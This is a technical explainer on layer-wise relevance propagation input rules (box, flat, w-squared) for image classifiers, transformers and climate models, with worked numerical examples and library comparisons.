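Many public image classifiers receive normalised pixels. The usual preparation subtracts a mean μ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation σ, so that the values are centred near zero. The bounds undergo the same change:

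$$l = \frac{0 - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The most common constants come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They give each channel a different range:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.118 | 2.249 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.036 | 2.429 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.804 | 2.640 |

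Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* computes these numbers instead of hard-coding them. It passes 0 and 1 through the same normalisation function that prepares the photograph, and uses the two results as the bounds. This is a good habit because the bounds stay correct if someone changes the constants.

### Bounds that are too narrow

The easiest mistake to make is to normalise the image but leave the bounds at 0 and 1. Suppose the three pixels in the running example are red-channel values. After normalisation, black is −2.118 and white is 2.249. A neuron with weights (0.458, −0.229, 0.229) and a bias of 0.47 then has the same activation as before for every image.

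The table compares correct and incorrect bounds for two images, which it lists by their original pixel values.

| Image | Activation | Relevance, correct bounds | Relevance, bounds left at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1.227, 0.851, −0.578) |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.35) | 0.25 | (0.114, 0.086, 0.050) | (−4.72, 8.72, −3.75) |

In the first image, the third pixel is black, which is its lowest possible value, and its weight is positive, so its relevance should be zero. With the wrong bounds, its value of −2.118 is below the supposed minimum of 0, so its distance from that minimum is negative and the pixel appears to count against the neuron.

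The denominator is almost zero for the second image, because the q values of −0.17, 0.314 and −0.135 add up to only 0.009. Normalised values of 0 and 1 are a medium grey (0.485) and a lighter grey (0.714), so the supposed corner is an ordinary image at which the neuron is still active, with a sum of 0.241. The denominator is the activation minus 0.241, so it is zero for any image with exactly that activation and negative for any image with a lower one.

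A software safeguard against division by zero helps very little here. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that the library adds a small constant to the denominator while keeping its sign. The box rule's default constant is 0.000001, which barely changes a denominator of 0.009.

Checking the total won't reveal the error either, since the wrong relevances in both rows still add up to the activation. But if the hidden layers use only the z-plus rule and the output score is positive, correct bounds cannot give any pixel negative relevance, so a clearly negative value indicates that some pixels lie outside the bounds.

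### Bounds that are too wide

Bounds that are too wide are harder to notice, because all the shares remain non-negative and still sum to one. Suppose the bounds are −B and B. The q values are then

$$q_{ij} = \begin{cases} |w_{ij}|\,(B + x_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0 \\ |w_{ij}|\,(B - x_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0 \end{cases}$$

As B grows, x_i becomes negligible beside it and the shares approach

$$\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'j}|}$$

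The rule has then lost the property that distinguished it from the w-squared rule. Its shares depend only on the weights, in proportion to their absolute size instead of their squares. For the running example, with pixels coded from 0 to 1, different bounds give these shares:

| Bounds | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
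| −1 and 1 | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.231 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.552 | 0.207 | 0.241 |
| −100 and 100 | 0.502 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Even bounds of −1 and 1 reverse the order of the black and grey pixels, because black is then in the middle of the assumed range and the rule no longer treats it as the best possible value for a negative weight. Mid-grey images have the limiting shares even with correct bounds, since every pixel is equally far from both ends of the range, and very wide bounds make the rule treat every image as if it were mid-grey.

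The example code on Zennit's download page sets the bounds to −3 and 3. Its input is random noise, so the exact range doesn't matter there, but someone might copy the line and use it with photographs. Under ImageNet normalisation, a black pixel in the red channel has the value −2.118. This should be the lower bound, so that a black pixel with a positive weight receives no relevance. With a bound of −3, the black pixel's distance from the bound is 0.882 and a white pixel's is 5.249, so the black pixel receives about 17% as much relevance as a white one with the same weight.

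A milder version of the problem arises when code uses one pair of bounds for all three channels. The script *lrp general6* takes the lowest and highest bounds over the channels. Its active settings use a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 for every channel, so each channel runs from −1 to 1 and the shared bounds are exact. With the ImageNet constants, the shared range would be −2.118 to 2.640, which is too wide for every channel.

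SignXAI's *PyTorch Implementation*, documentation for another explanation package, gives an example with bounds of −123.68 and 151.061. These look like the limits of the 0 to 255 pixel range after subtracting a different mean from each channel. If so, the bounds span about 275 units, although each channel spans only 255. An error of this size changes the heatmap only slightly, but separate bounds for each channel avoid it with no drawback.

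### Shifting and rescaling the pixels

With the right bounds, the box rule gives the same explanation however the pixels are coded. Let a new coding multiply pixel i by a positive number a_i and add a constant d_i. To keep the neuron's activation the same for every image, the weights and the bias must change as well:

$$x_i' = a_i x_i + d_i, \qquad w_{ij}' = \frac{w_{ij}}{a_i}, \qquad b_j' = b_j - \sum_i \frac{w_{ij} d_i}{a_i}$$

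Converting the bounds in the same way as the pixels multiplies every distance by a_i, because the constant d_i cancels. The weight is divided by a_i, so each q, and therefore each share, stays the same. If a_i is negative, as when black and white are swapped, the two bounds trade places and the weight changes sign, but the result is still the same.

In the coding from −1 to 1, the running example has pixel values (1, −1, 0), weights (1, −0.5, 0.5) and a bias of 0.5. The distances from the least favourable values are 2, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the absolute values of the weights gives 2, 1 and 0.5 again, so the relevances are still (1.143, 0.571, 0.286). The basic rule's relevances changed under the same recoding.

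The three rules differ in which changes of coding affect them:

| Change of coding | Basic rule | w-squared rule | Box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to the pixels | Different result | Same result | Same result |
| Multiply all pixels by one constant | Same result | Same result | Same result |
| Multiply pixels by different constants | Same result | Different result | Same result |

ImageNet normalisation shifts the pixel values and scales the three channels by slightly different factors. Only the shift changes the basic rule's heatmaps. The unequal factors have a small effect on the w-squared rule, since the standard deviations of 0.229 and 0.224 change the ratio of the squared weights by about 4.5%.

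This invariance applies to one network written in two ways. A network trained from scratch on recoded images will generally learn different weights, so its heatmaps may differ.

### Biases and neurons that never switch off

Montavon and colleagues derive the rule under two conditions: zero must lie between the bounds, so l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, and no bias may be positive. Together these conditions ensure that the neuron is inactive at its corner. The sum there is

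$$p_j = \sum_i \left( l_i w_{ij}^{+} + h_i w_{ij}^{-} \right) + b_j$$

and under the two conditions no term in it can be positive.

The conditions are stricter than the argument requires, because only the total p_j has to be zero or negative. They also depend on how the pixels are coded, even though the rule does not. If the pixels are recoded to run from −1 to 1, the example neuron's bias becomes 0.5, which breaks the second condition. Its sum at the corner is still −1.5, so the root point still exists.

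The argument fails only for a neuron that is active for every possible image. If the example neuron has a bias of 2, with pixels again coded from 0 to 1, its lowest possible sum is 1, and its activation for the image (1, 0, 0.5) is 4.5. The bias does not enter q, so the q values are still 2, 1 and 0.5, and the box rule distributes all 4.5 among the pixels. The corresponding root point, (−0.286, 1.286, −0.143), lies outside the box, beyond the corner. If the image is the corner itself, the activation is 1 but every q is zero, so the rule is undefined.

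For the positive biases in existing networks, Montavon and colleagues add the positive part of the bias to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j} + \max(0, b_j)} R_j$$

With a bias of 2, the denominator is 5.5. The pixels receive (1.636, 0.818, 0.409), and the bias keeps the remaining 1.636.

This prevents division by zero at the corner, but it gives up the invariance, because a neuron's bias changes whenever the coding shifts. The original example neuron computes the same function in both codings, but its bias is −0.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. In the first coding, the corrected formula changes nothing and the pixels receive a total of 2. In the second, the denominator rises from 3.5 to 4, the relevances become (1, 0.5, 0.25), and the remaining 0.25 stays with the bias.

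One could avoid this by adding the lowest possible sum, max(0, p_j), in place of the bias. For the neuron with a bias of 2, the denominator would be 4.5 and the pixels would receive (2, 1, 0.5). The remaining 1 is the activation the neuron would have whatever the image contained, so it makes sense not to assign it to any pixel. Recoding the pixels would not change these values.

Software may leave out the bias. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a package for the Julia programming language, includes the bias in the denominator and then subtracts its positive and negative parts, so the bias cancels out and the pixels receive all of the neuron's relevance. The package's heatmaps can therefore differ from those of the 2015 formula wherever a first-layer bias is positive. The pixels' total relevance is higher, and neurons with large positive biases have more influence on the pattern.

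### Three linear passes

Montavon and colleagues give an algorithm that applies the rule without searching for root points. It consists of matrix multiplications and one division per neuron. The multiplications use the weight matrix W, its positive and negative parts W⁺ and W⁻, and the lists x, l and h, which hold the pixel values and their lower and upper bounds.

1. Pass the image through W, the lower bounds through W⁺ and the upper bounds through W⁻, all without biases. Subtract the last two results from the first to get the denominators:

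$$s = W^{\top} x - (W^{+})^{\top} l - (W^{-})^{\top} h$$

2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its denominator: n_j = R_j / s_j.

3. Pass n back through the same three matrices, and multiply each result by the corresponding input:

$$R_i = x_i (W n)_i - l_i (W^{+} n)_i - h_i (W^{-} n)_i$$

For the running example, the three forward passes give 2.5, 0 and −1, so the denominator is 2.5 − 0 + 1 = 3.5. Dividing the relevance of 2 by 3.5 gives n = 0.571. In the backward pass, the image term is (1.143, 0, 0.286), the lower-bound term is zero, and the upper-bound term is (0, −0.571, 0). Subtracting the last two from the first gives (1.143, 0.571, 0.286), as before, with the black pixel's relevance coming entirely from the upper-bound term.

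W⁺ and W⁻ are the same for every image, so a program can compute them once. It can also store the results of the two forward passes for the bounds, since these don't depend on the image.

In a convolutional layer, convolutions replace the matrix multiplications. Many such layers pad the image with a border of zeros. The program should pass arrays of bounds the same size as the image through the layer, so that the border contains zeros in all three passes and receives no relevance. Computing one constant per filter instead would treat the border as if it contained real pixels, and some relevance would be lost at the edges of the image.

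Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* describes the same structure in general form. The library builds each LRP rule from several versions of the input, each paired with its own version of the layer's parameters, and the box rule needs three such pairs. Users supply only the bounds, which Zennit's ZBox rule requires as two arguments, low and high. Each can be a single number or an array of shape (1, 3, 1, 1), which holds one value per colour channel. The Julia-XAI version, ZBoxRule(low, high), accepts either two numbers or two arrays of the same size as the input.

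## The flat rule and the receptive field

Unlike the w-squared and box rules, the flat rule ignores the weights as well as the pixel values. It sets q_ij = 1 for every input connected to neuron j, so each of the neuron's n_j inputs receives an equal share:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j} R_j$$

The *API Reference* for RelevancePropagation.jl, a Julia package for LRP, gives the same formula. An input counts as connected if the layer has a weight for it, even if that weight is zero after training.

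The neuron in the running example has three inputs and a relevance of 2, so every pixel receives 0.667:

| Rule | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| w-squared | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Box | 1.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| Flat | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The shares are positive and sum to one, so the flat rule is consistent. No recoding of the pixels can change the shares, not even scaling each colour channel by a different factor. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the rule with the musical flat sign and mention that it is invariant to translations of the input.

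A drawback of the flat rule is that it can assign relevance to a pixel that contributes nothing to the activation. If the third pixel is black, the activation is 1.5 and the flat rule gives every pixel 0.5, while the box rule gives the third pixel zero.

Deep Taylor decomposition offers little support for the flat rule. Equal shares correspond to a root point, as almost any shares do, but reaching it requires changing each pixel by an amount inversely proportional to its weight. In the running example, the root point is (0.667, 0.667, −0.167), which lies outside the pixel range. If the third weight were 0.01 instead of 1, the third pixel would have to change by about 50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument for the flat rule is a different one, which began with an older kind of image classifier.

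### From local descriptors to convolutional networks

Before deep networks, many image classifiers relied on local descriptors, which are fixed numerical summaries of small image regions. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* studies one such classifier, which uses Fisher vectors. Each descriptor divides a region into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and records the strength of brightness changes in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. The classifier compresses these to 80 and combines the descriptors from the whole image into one long vector.

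LRP can pass relevance back through these steps as far as the individual descriptors. The last step to the pixels is harder, because a descriptor summarises a region without recording what each pixel contributed. Bach and colleagues had therefore spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over all the pixels in its region, so their heatmaps for these classifiers could be no finer than the descriptors.

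The 2016 paper calls the level at which this even spreading begins the "mapping influence cut-off point". Below it, how relevance moves depends only on the receptive field (the set of pixels that can affect a neuron or descriptor), and no longer on the classifier's computations.

The paper then shows that the cut-off can move in either direction. For the Fisher vector classifier, it moves the cut-off down by calculating relevance for each of a descriptor's 16 cells and spreading it over that cell alone, which makes each descriptor's contribution 16 times finer. In an example for the class "chair", the finer heatmap shows that the classifier mostly used the structure of the object itself, which was hard to see in the coarser one.

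For a convolutional network, the paper moves the cut-off up and spreads relevance evenly in the lowest convolutional layer instead of applying the basic rule. It describes the general procedure as substituting "flat weights" for everything below the cut-off. The idea of the flat rule was therefore already in this 2016 paper, although Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl both credit the rule to the later *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*.

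The 2016 paper points out that applying the basic rule and then averaging each neuron's messages over its inputs gives the same result as the flat rule. The same is true of any rule that conserves relevance. Each row of the table above averages 0.667.

### Why only location matters

A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at many positions in the image. Each position has one neuron per filter, and all of these neurons receive input from the same window of pixels. The flat rule divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, so a filter that detects vertical edges and one that detects red patches distribute relevance in the same way.

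This means that the rule needs only the total relevance at each position. Let S_u be the sum of the relevances of all the neurons at position u, and let m_u be the number of pixels in their window. After adding the colour channels together, the relevance of pixel p is

$$R_p = \sum_{u:\, p \in \text{window}(u)} \frac{S_u}{m_u}$$

The flat rule always gives a pixel's red, green and blue values equal relevance, so even before the channels are added, the heatmap cannot show that the network relied on one colour channel more than another.

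The argument for ignoring the filters is that small windows contain little detail worth explaining. An edge or a colour contrast depends on a group of pixels, so knowing which of nine neighbouring pixels contributed most rarely helps a person understand the decision. The higher layers have already determined how much each position matters. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the flat rule as carrying the relevance of higher neurons to the input through their receptive fields, without further transformation.

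The early work on descriptors spread relevance evenly because the connection to individual pixels was unclear, but in a convolutional network every weight is known, so discarding the detail is a choice. The 2016 paper defends this choice on practical grounds. Coarse heatmaps show which areas the classifier used, while fine ones show the local visual cues, and a pathologist might want the first to locate a tumour and the second to check the classifier's reasons. This is a good argument for having both heatmaps, but it does not show that the even shares are closer to what a filter computed.

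### Fully connected layers

In a fully connected layer every neuron is connected to every input. All the neurons then have the same receptive field, and location no longer distinguishes them. If there are n inputs, each one receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{R_j}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j R_j$$

The result is the same for every input. Neurons A and B from the earlier example show the problem:

| Pixel values | Relevance of A and B | Pixels, w-squared rule | Pixels, flat rule |
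|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 2 and 0 | (1.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.667, 0.667) |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 and 2 | (0.333, 1.333, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.667, 0.667) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |

The flat rule produces the same heatmap for the first two images, although different neurons respond to them. This heatmap spreads relevance evenly, which satisfies conservation but does not explain the prediction.

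*Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* calls the resulting relevances meaningless and suggests that the w-squared rule might work better for such layers. It does work better in the table, because A and B have different weights. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also describe the flat rule as unsuitable for fully connected layers. The presets in RelevancePropagation.jl assign the flat rule to the first layer only if that layer is convolutional. A fully connected first layer keeps the basic rule with a small added constant.

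### A pass of ones

Software can apply the flat rule without a separate calculation of how many inputs each neuron has. tdhook, a Python library whose LRP code adapts Zennit's, does it in four steps:

1. Run the layer normally, so that the rest of the network receives its usual input.
2. Run the layer again with all inputs and weights set to one and all biases set to zero. Each neuron's output is now n_j, the number of its inputs.
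3. Divide each neuron's relevance by this number, plus a constant of 0.000001.
4. Pass the results back through the gradient function of the altered layer, which adds up what each input receives.

In the running example, the second step gives 3 and the third gives 0.667, which the fourth step sends to each pixel. Montavon and colleagues recommend implementing the z-plus rule the same way, by copying the layer, changing its weights, and reusing the existing forward and gradient functions. Their version also multiplies the result by the layer's inputs, which is unnecessary here because every input is 1.

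Setting the biases to zero prevents relevance from being lost. If the bias were also one, the relevance would be split four ways, so each pixel would receive 0.5 and the remaining 0.5 would be lost. Zennit's documentation describes the rule as the w-squared rule with all parameters set to ones, and someone writing their own version could think this includes the biases. tdhook's w-squared rule loses relevance in a similar way because it includes the squared bias in the denominator. In the running example, the denominator is 6.25 instead of 6, and the pixels receive 1.92 of the available 2.

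### A small blur

The flat rule's effect on a heatmap depends on the size of the first layer's filters and on their stride, which is the distance between neighbouring filter positions. Zennit's tutorial applies the rule to the first layer of VGG11, an image classifier whose first filters cover 3 by 3 pixels and have a stride of 1.

A ninth of the relevance of each neuron in that layer goes to each pixel in its window. Away from the borders, every pixel lies in nine windows, so its relevance is the average of S over the 3 by 3 positions around it. This operation, known in image editing as a box blur, softens the heatmap by about one pixel in each direction, which is hardly noticeable in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

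Using the flat rule in several such layers repeats the blur. The following table shows how a relevance of 1 at a single position spreads without pooling between the layers. A pixel's share is the product of its shares along the two axes.

| Flat layers | Area covered | Shares along one axis | Central pixel | Corner pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 by 3 | (1, 1, 1) / 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 5 by 5 | (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) / 9 | 0.111 | 0.012 |
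| 3 | 7 by 7 | (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1) / 27 | 0.067 | 0.001 |

With more layers, the spread of relevance approaches a bell curve. The centre of the receptive field therefore receives more relevance than the edges, even though each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs.

Pooling layers, which reduce the resolution between convolutions, widen the area much faster. An example in RelevancePropagation.jl uses the flat rule in the first four convolutional layers of VGG11, which have two pooling layers between them. A neuron in the fourth layer can then affect the relevance of up to 26 by 26 pixels. The relevance may be spread unevenly over this area, because the pooling layers in the example still use a rule that depends on the activations. Kohlbrenner and colleagues treat the number of flat layers as a way to control the scale of the heatmap. The presets in both packages use the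 flat rule only in the first layer.

### Grid patterns from larger strides

The blur is uniform when the stride is 1, but larger strides can add a pattern. Zennit's tutorial also uses the flat rule for ResNet18, whose first layer has 7 by 7 filters with a stride of 2, so the windows are centred on every second pixel. Along one axis, a pixel at the centre of a window lies in three windows, while a pixel between two centres lies in four.

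In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so a pixel lies in 9, 12 or 16 windows. Suppose that every position in the layer above has the same relevance, S = 1. Each window covers 49 pixels, so the pixels receive these amounts:

| | Column through window centres | Column between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Row through window centres | 9/49 = 0.184 | 12/49 = 0.245 |
| Row between centres | 12/49 = 0.245 | 16/49 = 0.327 |

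This block of four pixels repeats across the image. The brightest pixels receive 78% more relevance than the faintest, although the layer above treats every position alike and the calculation does not use the image.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains the same effect in networks that generate images. Those networks enlarge small images with transposed convolution, which the backward pass of a convolutional layer also uses. Windows overlap unevenly whenever the stride does not divide the filter size. With a 3 by 3 filter and a stride of 2, they overlap more unevenly than in ResNet18's first layer, because some pixels lie in four times as many windows as others. CaffeNet's 11 by 11 filters with a stride of 4 cover each pixel 4, 6 or 9 times.

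A generating network could learn weights that cancel the unevenness, though Odena and colleagues find that this is difficult. The flat rule has no learned weights that could cancel it.

Learned weights can also cause grids when the overlap is even. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* and similar work trace these patterns to strided layers in ordinary image classifiers. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 filter, a stride of 2, and weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1. For an image of all ones, the gradient is −1 at every fourth pixel and 1 elsewhere. If each position had a relevance of 1, the basic rule would produce the same pattern at half the strength. The flat rule would give every pixel 0.25, because no windows overlap.

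So the flat rule removes the patterns that come from the filters and leaves the one that comes from the overlap. The remaining pattern is predictable and therefore easy to remove. For ResNet18, averaging the heatmap over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels is enough, since the four amounts in the table always add up to 1, but this halves the resolution.

One could also keep the full resolution by replacing q = 1 with

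$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{c_i}$$

where c_i is the number of windows that contain pixel i. Pixels in many windows then receive a smaller share from each. For ResNet18 with S = 1 everywhere, every pixel away from the borders receives exactly 0.25. Each neuron's shares still sum to one, so the change preserves conservation.

In practice, the relevance above the first layer is very uneven, and the grid is easiest to see where that relevance varies slowly. Dots or lines spaced one stride apart may come from the overlap between receptive fields, so it makes sense to check the overlap before looking for a cause in the photograph.

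### Image borders and padding

Pixels near the edge of an image lie in fewer windows, and the relevance they receive depends on the padding. VGG11's first layer pads the image with a one-pixel border of zeros, so a window is centred on every real pixel. A window centred on a corner pixel contains four real pixels, and one centred on any other edge pixel contains six.

The pass of ones handles this correctly as long as the program replaces the inputs before the layer adds its padding. The border then still contains zeros, and the neurons at the corners and edges count four and six inputs instead of nine. They divide all their relevance among real pixels. With S = 1 at every position, this produces a slight frame:

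| Pixel | Relevance, counting real pixels only | Relevance, dividing by nine everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.694 | 0.444 |
| Middle of an edge | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| One pixel in from the middle of an edge | 1.167 | 1 |
| Interior | 1 | 1 |

If a program divides relevance only among the real pixels under each three-by-three filter, the outermost pixels are too faint and the pixels just inside them are too bright, but the total is correct. A program that divides by nine everywhere loses some relevance to the padding. For an even heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels, the loss is about 0.6% of the total. It would be larger if the network relied on objects at the edge of the picture.

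Without padding, no window is centred on an outermost pixel. A corner pixel lies in only one 3 by 3 window, so it receives a ninth as much relevance as an interior pixel. The total is conserved, but the heatmap fades towards its edges even when relevance is uniform in the layer above.

### Patches that do not overlap

A standard vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a token, with a single linear layer. This step, the patch embedding, is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its filter size.

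Every pixel now belongs to exactly one patch. If the neurons that encode a patch have a total relevance of S, the flat rule gives each of the patch's 256 pixels S/256. A heatmap of a 224 by 224 photograph therefore consists of 196 uniform squares.

The other input rules can produce detail inside the squares, but they cannot move relevance between them. Let P be a patch, and write j ∈ P for the neurons that encode it. These neurons receive input only from pixels in P, so for any rule that conserves relevance

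$$\sum_{i \in P} R_i = \sum_{j \in P} \sum_{i \in P} R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{j \in P} R_j$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the input rule, so switching from the box rule to the w-squared or flat rule leaves every patch total unchanged. The flat heatmap is the box-rule heatmap averaged over each patch. Someone who only wants to rank the patches can use whichever rule is easiest to implement.

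A weaker version of this result holds for overlapping convolutions. A neuron whose window lies entirely inside or outside a region contributes the same amount to that region under every conservative rule, so the region's total relevance can differ between rules only because of windows that cross its boundary. With 3 by 3 filters, these windows cover a very thin strip, so the input rule can have little effect on a large object's total unless the relevance is concentrated at the object's outline or large positive and negative relevances cancel.

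Recent work on transformers often treats the patch embedding as an ordinary linear layer. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) group it with other steps that reduce an image's resolution and use one formula for all of them. Their derivation uses the z-plus rule, but their software uses the gamma rule, with each positive weight increased by a quarter. Where windows overlap, each input receives relevance from every window that contains it, as in the flat rule.

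This choice brings back the basic rule's problem with negative pixels. According to Zennit's documentation, the original gamma rule may only be used with positive inputs, but normalised photographs contain many negative values. In the running example with pixels coded from −1 to 1, the image (1, −1, −1) has an activation of 1.5. If the bias is left out of the denominator, the gamma rule gives relevances of (1.667, 0.667, −0.833), compared with (1, 0.5, 0) under the box rule. Both add up to 1.5, so if the three pixels formed a patch, its total would be right but the relevances of its individual pixels would be misleading.

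The equality of patch totals holds only if the rule passes on all of the relevance. Nishankar and colleagues state that their rule conserves relevance except for the amounts absorbed by the bias and the stabilising constant. The loss to the constant can matter if the constant is large. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) explains a transformer-based model using the basic rule with a constant of 0.25 in its convolutional and linear layers. A neuron whose contributions sum to 2.5 would then lose 9% of its relevance, and one whose contributions sum to 0.25 would lose half. Patches that depend on weakly activated neurons would therefore lose a larger share of their relevance.

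The layers above have a much greater influence on the patch totals, and no input rule can recover the relevance they lose. Attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, uses weights that depend on the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that this breaks conservation, as does the normalisation of each token, and that several methods restore it by holding these quantities fixed during the backward pass. Nishankar and colleagues found that holding the attention weights fixed retained 0.82 of the relevance, while an approximation that also passed relevance through them retained 0.29.

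A token also contains information about where its patch lies in the image, usually as a position embedding added to the patch embedding, so some of the token's relevance may belong to the position instead of the pixels. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that heatmaps made from the position embeddings' relevance alone performed about as well as an existing method that ignores this relevance. These heatmaps also tended to cover whole objects, while the existing method picked out a few patches. Anyone applying an input rule to a transformer must therefore first decide whether the relevance of a patch's position should count towards its pixels.

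## When the input value is ignored: zeros, embeddings and measured features

The w-squared and flat rules divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs without using the inputs' values. For photographs there is little reason to ignore the values, because the box rule uses them and needs only the pixel range. Many other inputs have no fixed range, and for some of them a zero or a negative sign is unrelated to how much the input matters. Whether ignoring the values helps depends mainly on what zero means in the data.

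### When zero carries information

The basic rule never gives relevance to an input of zero, which suits data in which zero means absence. For example, if a network's inputs count how often each word occurs in a document, a word with a count of zero is absent from the document and cannot be highlighted.

Climate researchers often replace temperatures with anomalies, which are deviations from the usual temperature for the place and season. An anomaly of zero means the temperature is average, which can be good evidence. If a network forecasts ordinary rainfall because the tropical Pacific is no warmer or colder than usual, it relies on inputs of zero, but the basic rule gives those inputs no relevance.

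Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, call methods that multiply by the input value "ignorant to zero input". Their simplest example is a network that has learned to add the cosines of its inputs. When every input is zero, each one contributes cos(0) = 1 to the output, but these methods assign it zero relevance.

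### Two benchmarks with known contributions

For most networks, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore invented the function that the network had to learn. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 grid points, using spatial correlations from real observations. Each grid point had its own piecewise linear function, and the output was the sum of these functions' values. The true contribution of a grid point is therefore the value of its function.

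A fully connected network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the variance in the output for new maps, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Across 100,000 of these maps, the basic rule's heatmaps had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, which no other method clearly beat. The z-plus rule, in the version that keeps only positive contributions, did worse. All its relevances have the same sign as the prediction, so in one example the whole Atlantic appeared to raise the output when it actually lowered it.

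However, this benchmark could not penalize the basic rule for assigning no relevance to zero inputs, because those inputs contribute nothing by design. Mamalakis and colleagues required every grid point's function to be zero at an anomaly of zero, on the reasonable assumption that an average ocean produces an average climate. The comparison also left out the w-squared and flat rules.

The 2022 benchmark did include the flat rule. Its images have 65 by 65 pixels and show the outlines of circles and squares, with a value of 1 for outline pixels and 0 for the background. A convolutional network had to decide which of the two shapes covered more pixels, and after training on 450,000 images it was right more than 99% of the time. Pixels in the winning shape count for the decision, pixels in the other shape count against it, and the background contributes nothing. In example images, the variants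 of LRP had roughly these correlations with the true contributions:

| Rules | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| z-plus rule in every layer | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, z-plus rule in convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same combination, with the flat rule at the bottom | 0.7 |

Mamalakis and colleagues also checked many other samples, where the combination without the flat rule was consistently the best and the z-plus rule alone was the worst. The flat rule probably lowers the correlation because its blur moves some relevance from the thin outlines onto the background, where the true contribution is zero.

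They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer so that the network made exactly the same predictions as before. The outlines now had the value 0 and the background −1. Of the four variants, only the one with the flat rule produced the same heatmap as before. The others gave no relevance to the outlines and highlighted the background pixels next to them. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar results, so the adjusted biases did not cause the difference.

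The variant that did best with the first coding missed the shapes entirely with the second. Its high correlation depended partly on the first coding setting the background to zero, which Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge favoured such methods. They did not test the w-squared or box rules, but both would pass the shift test if the box rule's bounds moved with the pixels. Neither rule would spread relevance evenly over each filter, so they might also lose less detail than the flat rule.

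### Compared with what?

To judge the heatmaps of the shifted images, Mamalakis and colleagues had to choose a new baseline, the input from which they measure contributions. They used an image with the value −1 everywhere. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that even a linear model has no single correct explanation until someone makes this choice. If the output is the sum of each input times its weight, and x̂ is the baseline, the contribution of input i is

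$$w_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

The basic rule's answer is the special case in which the baseline is zero.

They illustrate this with a network that estimates the average temperature of the globe from a map of one year's temperatures. The aim is to estimate the part of the temperature that comes from outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, and to ignore natural fluctuations. For a simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this one estimate with four different baselines:

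| Baseline | Estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Areas that contribute most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

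With a baseline of zero, the tropics dominate the heatmaps because their warmth explains why the Earth is not at freezing point. This attribution is correct but of little use to someone studying global warming. The heatmaps come from integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, two methods that let the user set the baseline and whose results agreed almost completely. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that LRP uses a baseline of zero unless the user modifies it.

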